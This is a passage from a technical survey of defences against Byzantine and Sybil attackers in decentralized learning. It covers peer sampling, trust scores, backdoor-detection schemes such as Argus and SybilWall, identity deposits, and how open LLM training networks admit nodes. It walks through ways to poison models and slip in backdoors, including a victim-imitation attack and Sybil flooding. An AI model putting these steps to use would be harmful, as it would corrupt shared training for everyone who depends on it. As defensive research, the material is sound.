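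The same argument shows that no rule can meet the requirement unless the effective adversarial fraction is below 1/8. In the main experiments, that fraction was between 0.375 and 0.44. To get below 1/8 with 10 Byzantine nodes out of 100, each node would have to pull from at least 80 of the 99 others. With 100,000 nodes, it would need several thousand peers instead of 30. This is still far fewer than 20,000, so the method keeps its advantage in large networks, but the evidence that small samples work is only experimental.

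### What happens without an honest membership list

RPEL's calculation depends on each node drawing from a complete and honest list of participants. El Mrini and colleagues assume that every node can reach every other at the same cost, but do not say how nodes get the list. The odds change if a node draws from a flooded view. The following table shows how often eight or more of 15 pulled models are Byzantine, assuming independent draws.

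| Byzantine share of the addresses a node draws from | Chance per draw | Expected number among 18,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.42% | 76 |
| 30% | 5.0% | 900 |
| 50% | 50% | 9,000 |

The first row differs from the earlier calculation because independent draws can select the same node more than once. Doubling the Byzantine share from 10% to 20% raises the number of failures more than a hundredfold. RPEL would therefore need larger samples if the sampling protocol were even slightly biased, and no sample size would work if it were heavily biased.

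GRANITE's history could in principle supply the list, since it becomes a nearly complete record of the network's addresses and ignores repetition. RPEL would then need its larger safety margin mainly in the early rounds. Neither group tested GRANITE's history with RPEL. Belal and colleagues attacked the address lists but did not prove convergence, and the convergence proof by El Mrini and colleagues did not address such attacks.

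Pulling also lets attackers slow training, because a node that asks a Byzantine peer for its model may have to wait for the reply. RPEL assumes synchronous rounds in which honest nodes always reply promptly, so a node can identify any late sender as Byzantine. If honest nodes can also be slow, a node cannot tell whether a late peer is honest or Byzantine. El Mrini and colleagues leave this case open.

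BLADE (Ferreira, Alonso and Pereira, 2025) may be relevant here, since its full title refers to Byzantine-tolerant learning in an asynchronous and decentralized environment. *Hopper* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere, 2026) describes it as a defence that robustly aggregates model updates when data differ between nodes and some nodes are Byzantine. BLADE does not choose neighbours, so it would still need another protocol to keep honest peers in a node's view.

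### A later test of BASALT

Mukam and colleagues also tested BASALT, in a simulation relevant to GRANITE's results. It had 1,000 nodes with views of 20, and the Byzantine nodes behaved correctly for 10,000 rounds before they began to flood the network. The attack mainly targeted AUPE, which reduces the influence of addresses that arrive too often. AUPE counts all arrivals since the start, so a long honest period makes a later flood harder to detect. If a node has received every address about 200 times and Byzantine addresses then arrive ten times as often as honest ones, the Byzantine counts may be only about 30% higher than the honest ones after 1,000 rounds. With 20% Byzantine nodes, their share of the views under AUPE jumped from 20% to about 68% when the attack began.

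Hopper, the protocol Mukam and colleagues propose, halves its counts whenever its small memory fills, so that recent arrivals carry more weight. During the second half of the run, the Byzantine share of Hopper's views was on target in a network with 10% Byzantine nodes, but rose to about 26%, 47% and 70% in networks with 20%, 30% and 40%. BASALT did worse at every level, so with 30% Byzantine nodes, more than about 47% of the addresses in its views were Byzantine. This supports the finding of Belal and colleagues that BASALT with views of 20 cannot protect learning at that level, although the shares in BASALT's own evaluations were close to the best possible.

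GRANITE was not part of this comparison. A delayed attack should favour the defender in GRANITE, because 10,000 honest rounds would fill every history with honest addresses, and later repetition would not displace them. The histories would also retain every honest node that had since left. Mukam and colleagues measured only the composition of views and leave the effect on applications such as learning to future work.

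## Choosing neighbours by trust and reputation

Because GRANITE samples peers at random, a node that has received several poisoned models from one peer is as likely to pick that peer again as any other. In a reputation scheme, each node uses such evidence to score its peers, then chooses its neighbours or weights their models according to the scores.

A node can score three things:

- the models a peer sends, which it can test on its own data or compare with other models
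- what the peer says about the network, such as which nodes it has links to
- what other nodes say about the peer

A peer's honesty about its links and the usefulness of its models need separate scores because a peer can do well on one and badly on the other. An honest peer with very different data may always tell the truth about its links but send models that do not help. An attacker may tell the truth about its links and send poisoned models.

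### Beta trust scores

Many schemes use the Beta distribution to turn a record of good and bad experiences with a peer into a score. The distribution describes how likely each possible value is for the probability that the peer behaves well. *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) describes an early example by Jøsang and Ismail, which rated sellers.

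The distribution has two parameters, α and β. As *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) explains, both start at 1, which makes every probability equally likely. Each good experience adds 1 to α and each bad one adds 1 to β. The score is the mean of the distribution:

score = α / (α + β)

After eight good experiences and two bad ones, α = 9, β = 3 and the score is 0.75. Suppose the node then detects that the peer has sent false information. Before adding this bad experience, many schemes multiply both parameters by a forgetting factor, such as 0.9, so that recent behaviour counts more. Then α = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, β = 0.9 × 3 + 1 = 3.7, and the score falls to 8.1/11.8 = 0.69.

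Without forgetting, this one update would give almost the same result (9/13 = 0.69). Over time, however, a forgetting factor of 0.9 with one experience per round makes α + β settle at 10, however long the record is, so old good behaviour cannot outweigh many recent lies.

### Trust in what peers say about links

The most detailed scheme for choosing neighbours this way is DMTT, which Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026) present in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*. They designed it for mobile devices, whose links change as they move. A DMTT node does the following:

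1. It records which peers it can reach directly and how reliably messages get through.
2. When one of its links appears or disappears, it signs a claim about the change and sends it to its neighbours, which may forward it.
3. When it receives a claim, it treats the source as a witness. The witness's weight is its trust score times e^(−ξh), where h is the number of hops the claim has travelled and ξ sets how much distance counts.
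4. It adds up the weights for and against the link. It accepts the link if the share in favour is high enough and the support comes from enough different neighbours.
5. It updates its Beta score for each source. Claims that match its own observations or those of trusted witnesses raise α, while contradictions and spam raise β.

Suppose two honest witnesses with trust scores of 0.9 report a link and five liars deny it, all at the same distance. If the liars' scores have fallen to 0.05, the trust-weighted share of votes for the link is 1.8/2.05 = 0.88. If their scores are still 0.9, the share is only 1.8/6.3 = 0.29. The vote therefore works only once the node has detected the liars in some other way.

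DMTT's implementation checks whether peers lie about their neighbours. If peer j exchanges messages with node i in a round but leaves i out of its list of neighbours, the implementation treats the list as a lie.

Separately, the node scores each peer's usefulness by running the peer's model on the node's data and combining the accuracy with an estimate of how unfamiliar the data are to that model. A peer is eligible only if its usefulness is at least 60% of that of the node's own model, its trust score is at least 0.25, and the norm of its model is at most five times that of the node's own. The node then averages with the five eligible peers that have the best combined score, which also accounts for link quality and communication cost. DMTT thus changes a node's neighbours, but it can choose only from the peers within range.

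### How DMTT performed

Vaishnav and colleagues simulated 100 mobile nodes for 50 rounds, with 10% to 80% of them Byzantine. The nodes learned to recognise physical activities from the UCI HAR and PAMAP2 sensor datasets, which were split among them with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The Byzantine nodes sent models with heavy random noise and claimed to have links only to one another. The researchers measured each honest node's accuracy on its own held-out data, which makes training alone a strong baseline.

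On UCI HAR, plain averaging never exceeded 22%. DMTT did far better, but not always better than training alone:

| Byzantine nodes | DMTT | Training alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.0% | about 92% |
| 30% | 93.6% | about 92% |
| 50% | 88.0% | about 92% |
| 80% | 90.8% | 92.7% |

On UCI HAR, DMTT did not beat training alone at Byzantine fractions of 40% and above, with a low of 86.2% at 70%. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that DMTT beats training alone on both datasets at every Byzantine fraction. Byzantine models had no weight in the averages, so the shortfall probably came from averaging with honest peers whose data differed. On PAMAP2, DMTT stayed above 82.9%, and Vaishnav and colleagues report that it beat training alone throughout.

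The trust scores are probably not the reason for the method's success. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 in each of about 178,000 parameters, so the noise vector had a length of about 4,200 (10 × √178,000). The parameter vector of an honest network of this design typically has a length of perhaps 10 to 20, so the length test alone would reject every noisy model. Raising the trust threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point, which fits this explanation. BALANCE, as Fang and colleagues define it, should also have rejected such distant models, yet its accuracy fell to 7.8% with 70% Byzantine nodes. This may reflect how the comparison implemented the rule.

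The liars were also easy to catch because they left every honest node off their lists, including the recipient, so each recipient could tell that the list was false. By rounds 40 to 50, with 30% Byzantine nodes, honest peers had an average trust score of 0.986 and liars 0.012. A liar that included the recipient in each list would pass this check and lose trust only if other witnesses contradicted the rest of the list.

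### Scores that only weight models

*SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026) uses trust scores to weight nodes' models rather than to choose neighbours. In each round, the nodes elect a leader by voting on a shared ledger. The leader groups the nodes' models into clusters and updates each node's trust score according to how close its model is to the centre of the main cluster. It then averages the models in proportion to trust, leaving out nodes with low scores, and all nodes continue from the result.

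The main test used CIFAR-10 and three nodes, one of them malicious. Under four kinds of attack, accuracy was 57% to 59% without SwarmShield and about 71% with it. But without any attack, accuracy was about 58%, with or without SwarmShield. The attacks barely reduced accuracy, so something other than excluding the attacker must explain most of the gain.

SwarmShield also performs poorly against false labels, because a node that trains honestly on mislabelled data produces a model that looks normal. When 30% of nodes flipped labels, accuracy was 81.6%, but at 50% it was 2.4%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. On a heartbeat dataset with two classes, label flipping reduced accuracy to 40.8% without SwarmShield and to 2.0% with it, which means the model assigned nearly every example to the wrong class.

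*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) uses reputation both to choose participants and to weight their models. A node's selection score is 40% hardware, 20% spare capacity, 10% network speed and 30% reputation. A fast, idle machine with no reputation can therefore score 0.7, ahead of a peer with a perfect reputation and middling hardware, which scores 0.65. If an attacker ran the fast machine, its model would get no weight in the average, but the machine would still take an honest peer's place.

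### Honest nodes that look suspicious

A common objection to scoring models is that honest nodes with unusual data also get low scores. Argus, which Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Your Neighbors Know*, addresses this problem for backdoor attacks on image classifiers by letting nodes compare their suspicions:

1. A node searches each model it receives for a trigger, a small pattern of pixels that makes the model give the same label to almost any image.
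2. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours, who received the same model, what they found.
3. It rejects the model if at least κ of them report a similar pattern.
4. After several confirmed rejections, it ejects the sender permanently.

An honest node whose images mostly show cats produces a model that tends to predict "cat", which can look like a backdoor. But the trigger pattern each neighbour recovers from such a model depends on that neighbour's own data, so the patterns rarely match. If the backdoor is real, all the neighbours recover roughly the same pattern.

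Biswas and colleagues tested Argus on a fixed graph of 16 nodes with three neighbours each, two of them attackers. With very uneven CIFAR-10 data, nodes that relied on their own suspicions rejected 82% of all models, and their accuracy was 13 points below that of an ideal defence that knew the attackers. When they consulted other neighbours, they rejected only 14%. Accuracy was then 45.6%, against 48.4% for the ideal defence, and the backdoor worked on 6.9% of marked images instead of 78.0%. The results are less convincing on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where Argus rejected between 27% and 40% of honest models, depending on the trigger, although accuracy hardly suffered.

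Argus changes a node's neighbours only by removing them. Nodes do not look for replacements, so each removal leaves a node with fewer neighbours to learn from.

### False accusations

When nodes act on one another's reports, attackers can accuse honest peers or vouch for each other. Argus limits this by requiring κ matching reports, so κ should be higher than the number of attackers likely to send reports. It also assumes that every node has at least κ + 1 honest neighbours, since otherwise there may be too few honest nodes to report a real attacker.

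These two requirements conflict when there are many attackers. In a test with eight fully connected nodes, four of them malicious, κ was 3, so an honest node could reject a malicious model only if all three other honest nodes had found a similar trigger. Argus caught 16.4% of malicious models, and the backdoor worked on 26% of marked images. Four attackers could still supply three reports against an honest node, but their accusations failed because they sent random patterns, which rarely matched what the honest node had found.

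Another way to stop false accusations is to act only on evidence that anyone can check, like the conflicting signatures in SecureCyclon. Biswas and colleagues similarly suggest that when a sender gives different models to different neighbours, witnesses could attach a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model they received. However, there is no such proof that a model is bad, because its quality depends on the data used to judge it.

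A node can also ignore accusations against peers it knows. In *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems (extended version)* (2022), nodes use only their own observations to judge the peers that send them messages, so attackers cannot drive out a well-behaved neighbour by spreading opinions about it.

### Earning trust before attacking

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) notes that an attacker can behave well until it is trusted and then attack. *Absolute Trust* (2016) describes the same problem in file-sharing networks, where such a peer may be elected to a position of influence before attacking.

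Without forgetting, a peer that has behaved well for 100 rounds has a score of 101/102. It can then attack 100 times before its score drops to 0.5, the threshold that *Secure and Privacy-Aware Searching in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2011) uses to separate trustworthy peers from malicious ones. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, seven attacks in a row bring a perfect score below 0.5. But forgetting also restores an attacker's reputation, since seven good rounds bring a score of 0 back above 0.5.

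DMTT uses a factor of 0.9 with the lower threshold of 0.25. If each round brings one observation, a peer with a long good record is excluded only after lying in 14 consecutive rounds, and a single truthful round then readmits it. A peer that tells the truth in one round out of three keeps a score between 0.30 and 0.37 and is never excluded.

Vaishnav and colleagues expect DMTT to handle peers that alternate between truth and lies, because it lowers a peer's trust score when the evidence for that score is uncertain. But with their settings this penalty applies only if the standard deviation of the Beta distribution exceeds 0.3. When α + β has reached 10, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.15, so the penalty never applies to a peer that the node observes in every round.

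Forgetting also takes time to work. A surrounded node that averages equally with four attackers can take on nearly all of their model in three rounds, so a scheme that needs seven or fourteen bad rounds to react is too slow. It can stop an attacker from causing harm indefinitely, but the tests on the model itself have to stop the first few attacks.

### An attacker that imitates its victim

A model can pass those tests and still be malicious. Jeter, Vu and colleagues demonstrate this in *Stuck in the SAND* with the Selection Attack via Neighbor Deception (SAND), which targets a method called decentralized adaptive clustering. In this method, nodes look for peers with similar data. Node i gives peer j a similarity score sᵢⱼ, which is 1 divided by the loss of j's model on i's data, and selects j with probability

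pᵢⱼ = e^(τsᵢⱼ) / Σₖ e^(τsᵢₖ)

where τ controls how strongly nodes prefer similar peers.

The attacker cannot see the victim's data, so it takes the latest model the victim has shared, trains it for a few passes on images that contain a backdoor, and sends it back. The result still fits the victim's data well because it is mostly the victim's own model. More training makes the backdoor stronger but moves the model away from the victim's, which lowers its similarity score.

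Suppose a victim has 19 possible neighbours, 18 honest peers and one attacker. Each honest peer's model has a loss of 0.5 on the victim's data, which gives it a score of 2. The attacker's copy has a loss of 0.4 and a score of 2.5. With τ = 1, the victim picks the attacker 8% of the time and each honest peer 5% of the time. Raising τ to 10 makes the victim rely more on similarity, so it picks the attacker 89% of the time.

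Jeter and colleagues tested this with one attacker among 20 to 100 nodes on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Across the ten combinations of network size and dataset, nodes using adaptive clustering selected the attacker 2% to 42% more often than an arbitrary honest node. Nodes using random gossip selected the attacker between 4% less often and 10% more often.

These counts are weak evidence. They cover selections by the whole network rather than by the victim alone, whose choices matter most. Some are also too high for a single run. With 100 nodes and 100 rounds, the other 99 nodes can select the attacker at most 9,900 times if each does so once per round, but the paper reports 101,792 selections and does not explain the difference.

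On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate in the victim's model was above 60% and at times close to 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, it started at 100% and later declined, unless the attacker trained on 500 additional images. But the backdoor also persisted under random gossip, where imitation gives no advantage in selection. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that plain averaging lets a single attacker plant a backdoor than that imitation helps the attacker get selected.

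As a defence, Jeter and colleagues propose choosing neighbours partly at random and reshuffling them regularly, though they tested neither measure. Frequent reshuffling would give an attacker less time with its victim but could destabilise training.

The same attack would probably work against DMTT. A copy of the victim's model is about as useful on the victim's data as the original, has the right length, and can come from a node that reports its links accurately. Honest peers with different data would rank lower, so five such attackers could take all five places.

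### When all the witnesses belong to the attacker

A surrounded node gets its information about other nodes from the attacker. *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* describes schemes that rate a witness, meaning a node that reports on others, by how often it agrees with the majority. If most witnesses are Byzantine, they earn high ratings by agreeing with one another, and an honest witness looks unreliable.

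A node can use its direct experience to rate witnesses, the peers that report on other nodes. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) describes a system called TRAVOS that learns through repeated interactions which witnesses give reliable reports. This works if the node can check some of the reports itself. But a surrounded node deals only with attackers, so it can never find out that a report about a distant honest node was false.

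DMTT has a stricter mode that requires support for a link to arrive along k + 1 separate paths, to withstand k Byzantine nodes. All paths to a surrounded node pass through the attacker's machines, so an attacker with k + 1 of them around the victim can satisfy the rule. Argus has a better chance of resisting the attack because its nodes may contact their neighbours' neighbours directly. If the attackers also have honest neighbours, those neighbours can warn the victim. However, the victim must know who its neighbours' neighbours are, and in an open network it may have to ask the attackers, who can name one another.

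None of these schemes has a published test against a full eclipse. In the DMTT simulation, about half of all nodes were within range of each node. Even with 80% Byzantine nodes, an honest node had nine or ten honest peers in range on average, and the chance of having none in a given round was about 2 in a million. In SwarmShield's test, all nodes received the same averaged model, and SAND's test had only one attacker.

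Argus came closest, on a ring of 16 nodes with two adjacent attackers. Each honest node beside the pair had one attacker and one honest neighbour, and the only other node that could report on its attacker was the second attacker. The backdoor worked on 48.5% of marked images for these two nodes and on 5.7% for the rest. Losing honest reports about the attacker was enough to defeat most of the protection, even though each victim still had an honest neighbour.

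### Reputation compared with random sampling

If 30% of a network is Byzantine, random sampling gives a node about 30% Byzantine neighbours throughout training. A reputation scheme that recognised the attackers could in principle reduce this to zero. But attackers can try to raise any reputation score by behaving well, whereas good behaviour does not improve their chances of being selected under random sampling. If identities are easy to create, an attacker with a bad score can also rejoin under a new name.

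Reputation also takes repeated contact to build. In a network of 300 nodes with 20 fresh random neighbours per round, a node meets any given peer about once every 15 rounds. With 100,000 nodes and 30 neighbours, it meets that peer about once every 3,300 rounds, far more than the 200 rounds El Mrini and colleagues simulated at that size. Personal experience is therefore most useful in small networks or on fixed graphs. In large networks with changing neighbours, a node has to rely mainly on testimony from other nodes, which attackers can falsify.

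A node can combine the two approaches by reserving some slots for random peers. Suppose it fills 15 slots by reputation and five at random, and attackers with perfect scores take all 15. If 30% of the network is Byzantine and the draws are fair, all five random peers are Byzantine with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. With ten random slots, the probability is about 6 in a million. Most of the node's neighbours would still be Byzantine with only five random slots, so it would also need a filter that can find the few honest models.

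## What changes when identities are cheap

Each randomly filled slot in a view holds an attacker with probability f, the global Byzantine fraction, so random sampling protects a node only while f stays small. In an open network, where anyone can join with a new key or address, an attacker can raise f by creating more identities.

Suppose 30 of a network's 300 nodes are Byzantine, so f = 0.1. If the attacker adds 970 identities, the network has 1,270 members, 1,000 of them Byzantine, and f rises to 0.79. A perfect sampling protocol, which samples members uniformly, then fills about 16 of the 20 places in each view with Byzantine nodes. The table assumes that the 270 honest nodes draw independently.

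| Extra identities | f | Chance that most of a view is Byzantine | Honest nodes eclipsed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | under 1 in a million | almost 0 |
| 240 | 50% | 41% | 0.0003 |
| 970 | 79% | 99.6% | 2.3 |
| 2,400 | 90% | over 99.9% | 33 |

To control a fraction f of all identities in a network with H honest nodes, an attacker needs fH/(1 − f) identities. One computer can answer requests sent to 1,000 addresses, so the attacker does not need a separate machine for each identity. The attacker also does not have to train 1,000 models if it only wants to send poisoned ones.

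Ranked slots don't protect against an attacker who creates many identities, and GRANITE's threat model excludes this attack. If GRANITE's nodes still assumed 30 attackers, they would discard only 12 of their 20 models, even though about 16 would come from attackers.

### Rejoining under a new name

Reputation is also weaker when identities are easy to create, because a peer with a bad score can leave and rejoin as a stranger. A Beta trust score starts at 0.5, so any peer with a lower score gains by rejoining. With DMTT's forgetting factor of 0.9 and threshold of 0.25, a newcomer's score falls to 0.32 after one lie and 0.23 after two, so the attacker can use each identity for two rounds before it is excluded. An attacker with 970 identities, using 20 at a time, could continue for about 96 rounds, nearly twice as long as the DMTT simulation.

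A scheme can remove this incentive by giving newcomers a reputation near zero, but then honest newcomers have little influence until they build one up. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* starts every new identity at 0.5 and relies on established nodes having more weight when they vote on whether to accept a model. If votes counted in proportion to reputation, 970 newcomers at 0.5 would still outvote 270 honest nodes with perfect scores, by 485 to 270.

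One scheme used for comparison requires a puzzle for each new identity that takes five seconds of processor time to solve, so a single core could create 970 identities in 81 minutes. A harder puzzle would slow attackers further, but it would also burden honest participants whose machines are slow.

### Recognising Sybils by their models

Another approach is to let Sybils join, then try to identify them by their behaviour. FoolsGold, a method for federated learning, assumes that Sybils with a common goal send more similar updates than honest nodes do. The server compares every pair of participants' accumulated updates by cosine similarity and gives little weight to any participant whose updates closely resemble another's.

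In decentralized learning, a node receives models only from its neighbours. An attacker can therefore connect one Sybil to each honest node, which leaves the node with no second Sybil to compare it with. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, addressed this with SybilWall. It works as follows:

1. Each node keeps a signed history, which is the sum of all the models it has produced so far.
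2. In every round, it sends each neighbour its own history and one history from another node. It picks the second at random, with a weight proportional to e^(−0.8d), where d is the number of hops the history has travelled.
3. It compares its neighbours' histories with one another and with those it has received from more distant nodes.
4. It averages only its neighbours' models, giving less weight to those whose histories closely match another. Its own model always gets the maximum weight.

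The histories from distant nodes help a node recognise a Sybil neighbour whose twin is connected to another node. The signatures prevent nodes from altering the histories they pass on.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest nodes on a fixed graph, using four image datasets distributed very unevenly among the nodes. The Sybils either swapped the labels of two classes or planted a backdoor. With an average of four Sybil links per honest node, most of the alternatives failed on Fashion-MNIST, but FoolsGold and SybilWall were hardly affected. With one link per honest node, SybilWall was the most accurate method under label swapping. The backdoor's success rate rose slowly throughout training, so Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest stopping once accuracy levels off.

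Against SybilWall, attackers targeting a handwritten-digit task were more successful with fewer Sybil links. The defence therefore removed much of the advantage of having many identities, but it cannot stop a single attacker, because no other model closely resembles that attacker's. Combining SybilWall with the median made the attacks less successful but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

Sybils can also evade detection by making their models less similar. Werthenbach and Pouwelse point out that an attacker could add random noise to parameters that hardly affect the model's output. With enough computing power, the attacker could also start each Sybil's training from a different model. SybilWall assumes that the attacker lacks the computing power for this.

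The similarity assumption can fail when Sybils add independent noise. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested FoolsGold with ten simulated hospitals that trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. They measured the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.889 without an attack and 0.888 with 15 identical Sybils, but fell to 0.464 with five Sybils that each added strong independent noise. The honest hospitals then resembled one another more than the Sybils did, so FoolsGold suppressed the hospitals, and by the 26th round the Sybils had all the weight. The test used a server and did not include SybilWall, but SybilWall relies on the same assumption.

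SybilWall explicitly excludes eclipse attacks and assumes that every node has at least one honest neighbour. It builds on FoolsGold, which rescales its scores so that the most trusted participant always gets the top score. SybilWall does not appear to remove this step, so an eclipsed node would give at least one Sybil a high weight.

### An authority that admits members

The most direct way to limit f is to check who is joining. In Tertulino and colleagues' system, an authority such as a licensing board issues a signed credential to each hospital. A program on a shared ledger then accepts updates only from hospitals with valid credentials. A hospital that loses its credential cannot return under another name unless the authority approves it again.

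With this gate, the program rejected every Sybil, so performance was almost by definition the same as without an attack, even when 15 Sybils tried to join the ten hospitals. The comparison with robust aggregation is more informative. When ten Sybils trained on real records with reversed labels, median aggregation scored 0.186, far worse than guessing, because half of the participants were hostile.

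Credentials do not stop members from misbehaving. When the two largest hospitals reversed their own labels, the gate scored an average of 0.411 with ordinary averaging and 0.893 with the median. The gate kept the attackers in the minority, which is necessary for the median to work.

The approach assumes that the authority is honest and that nobody steals its signing key. It suits hospitals, which already have licences, but excludes volunteers who want to stay anonymous or can't find an institution to vouch for them. Certified nodes can still flood other nodes' views, so a gossip learning network would need both certification and a sampling protocol that resists flooding.

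### Addresses from many parts of the internet

BASALT can rank address blocks before individual addresses, which makes a thousand addresses from one provider much less useful. Bouchra Pilet, Frey and Taïani (2020), in *Foiling Sybils with HAPS in Permissionless Systems*, built a whole sampling service on a similar idea. (It is unrelated to the component of GRANITE that is also called HAPS.)

A HAPS node arranges the addresses it knows in a binary tree that branches at each bit where they differ. It groups addresses by their first few bits; using four bits, for example, gives up to 16 groups. To pick a peer, the node chooses a group at random and then follows the branches down, taking either side with probability ½. If all 16 groups contain peers, an attacker with 1,000 addresses in one group gets at most 1/16 of the picks. Nodes also ping each new address before storing it, which keeps out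 invented addresses.

Bouchra Pilet and colleagues argue informally that an attacker cannot fill a view that already covers several groups unless it controls a peer in every group. With 16 groups, that takes only 16 well-chosen addresses. The attacker would not fill the view immediately, because honest peers in the same groups still get some of the picks. However, the design assumes that participants are spread evenly over the address space. If a group's honest addresses all lie on one side of the first branching, an attacker's address on the other side gets half of that group's picks, however many honest nodes there are.

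Longer prefixes create more groups and make the attack more expensive, but they require nodes to keep larger views. HAPS formally excludes no one, but like BASALT, it is weak against botnets and disadvantages honest nodes in crowded blocks.

The evaluation simulated 1,000 peers without any attack. It included a protocol in which nodes average numbers with their neighbours, which is close to the averaging step in gossip learning. HAPS slowed this protocol only slightly.

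### Identities backed by deposits

A network can also require a deposit for each identity. *AetherWeave* (Alpturer, Doumanidis and Zohar, 2026) does this and also gives nodes a way to notice that they are probably eclipsed. Each node locks a fixed sum in a blockchain contract, then proves to other nodes that it has a deposit without revealing which one. An attacker with a share α of the deposits has the same share of the identities, however many internet addresses it controls.

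In a network of n nodes, each node keeps two tables of about s√n peers, where s is a small constant such as 4. In every round, a node does the following:

1. It draws a new random seed for each table. Each seed assigns every identity a number between 0 and 1, and selects those with numbers below s/√n.
2. It sends both seeds to all the peers in its first table. Each peer returns the matching records from its own first table. The peer's processor does this in a protected area, so the peer does not learn the seeds.
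3. It checks the signature and the proof of deposit in each record, and updates both tables.
4. It chooses its actual neighbours at random from the second table, which it never shows to anyone.

With 10,000 nodes and s = 4, a seed selects 4% of all identities, so each table holds about 400. Each of the 400 peers returns about 16 matching records per seed, so a node usually receives the same record from several peers. An attacker that withholds a record therefore has little effect as long as enough honest peers reply.

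AetherWeave also limits how many peers a node may contact in a round. Each request includes a commitment to the full list of peers the node will contact, along with one point on a secret straight line. If a node uses two different lists in the same round, it reveals two points. Anyone with both points can work out the line and, from it, the secret needed to destroy the node's deposit. In simulations, other nodes nearly always detected this violation within one round. The penalty applies only to excessive requests, not to sending poisoned models.

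### Noticing an eclipse by counting peers

An attacker cannot add identities to a node's selection, because the seed determines which ones belong there. The attacker can only withhold honest ones, which leaves the node with fewer records than it should have. If the number of distinct records falls below a threshold, the node raises an alarm.

To set the threshold, Alpturer and colleagues consider an attacker that splits the honest nodes into two groups. A node in the smaller group can discover at most half of the honest nodes and all of the attackers, which is a share of

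(1 − α)/2 + α = (1 + α)/2

of the network. For α = 0.25 this is 62.5%, or 250 of the expected 400 records. In a healthy network, they assume that a node can discover at least 90%, or 360 records. They set the threshold between these values, at 75%, or 300 records.

The table gives the chance of error for one node in one round. The first row applies the same calculation to a network of 300 nodes, and the other rows are from the paper.

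| Nodes in the network | Records expected | False alarm | Missed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 69 | about 6% | about 8% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| 100,000 | 1,260 | 3 in a billion | 21 in a billion |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 3 in 10²⁵ | 1 in 10²² |

In a network of 10,000 nodes, about four of the 7,500 honest nodes would raise a false alarm each round. In a network of 300, about 13 of the 225 honest nodes would, which is probably too many for an operator to investigate.

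But an even split is the hardest case to detect. An eclipsed node receives only the attacker's records. In the network of 300, that would be about 17 records instead of 69. A threshold of 35 would separate this from normal operation, with both error rates below 1 in 10,000. So the test could be useful even in a small training network if it were used mainly to detect individual eclipses.

The test depends on the deposits. If identities were free, an attacker with 1,000 of them could supply about 230 matching records to a node that expected 69, so the test would never raise an alarm.

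Alpturer and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the whole network. With high probability, either the honest nodes stay connected or most nodes in every smaller part raise the alarm. This holds even if the attacker knows all the seeds and decides which honest records each node receives.

However, the proof's constants imply that a network of 10,000 nodes, with attackers holding half the deposits, needs at least 880 neighbours per node if a quarter of the cut-off nodes may stay silent. The table has only 400 entries. In simulations under these conditions, 50 neighbours appeared to be enough, but a gossip learning node with 50 neighbours would still handle two and a half times as many models per round as one with 20.

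Alpturer and colleagues tested AetherWeave in simulations and in a modified Ethereum client, with up to 100 full nodes and two-minute rounds, but not in model training. They suggest that after an alarm, a node could try other bootstrap contacts or alert its operator. A node training a model could also stop averaging and train alone until its count recovered. It could do this after a single bad round, whereas a reputation scheme may need several.

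The main weakness of deposits is that any amount volunteers can afford is also affordable for attackers. With a $100 deposit, the attacker in the 300-node example could reach f = 0.5 by locking up another $24,000, and could withdraw the money afterwards if the attacker's nodes stayed within the request limit. Larger deposits exclude people without capital. *BASALT* objects to choosing peers by stake for this reason and warns that a few large holders would come to dominate the network.

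### How open training networks admit nodes

Most large training runs over the internet have so far avoided the problem by relying on a central party at some point. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 14 nodes, as permissioned. It also reports that only approved participants could help train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on the Psyche network.

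Psyche, developed by Nous Research, is the closest of these networks to the peer-to-peer systems in the eclipse literature. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, a coordinator in a blockchain contract holds the state of each run, while the nodes communicate peer to peer. LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* explains that each node's identity is a public key, and that nodes share training information through a gossip layer based on the HyParView and PlumTree protocols.

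Anyone can generate a public key for free. Alpturer and colleagues list HyParView and Cyclon among the protocols that do not address open networks with attackers. Psyche's test network compensates for this by screening computing providers centrally, but Nous Research promises a gradual move to open participation in *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*. Without screening, attackers could try to flood the gossip layer. The harm would depend on whether nodes could check their peers against the coordinator's records.

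Anyone could take part in training Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, but participants had no neighbours for an attacker to replace. They uploaded their updates to cloud storage, where a validator tested samples of them on small batches of data and selected the best for every participant to download. The validator also penalised participants whose updates did not improve the model on their assigned data in particular, which made it harder to copy someone else's work under a second name. Each participant was expected to have at least eight high-end GPUs, so running many productive identities would have been expensive. An attacker would have had to deceive the validator, or cut a participant off from the blockchain or the storage.

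Anyone could apply to help train Pluralis-8B, but a central server controlled admission. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes helped to train this 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. The server, called the Authorizer, could check each applicant's hardware, connection and software before issuing a short-lived signed credential. Nodes then checked one another's credentials directly. The operator could exclude a node simply by not renewing its credential.

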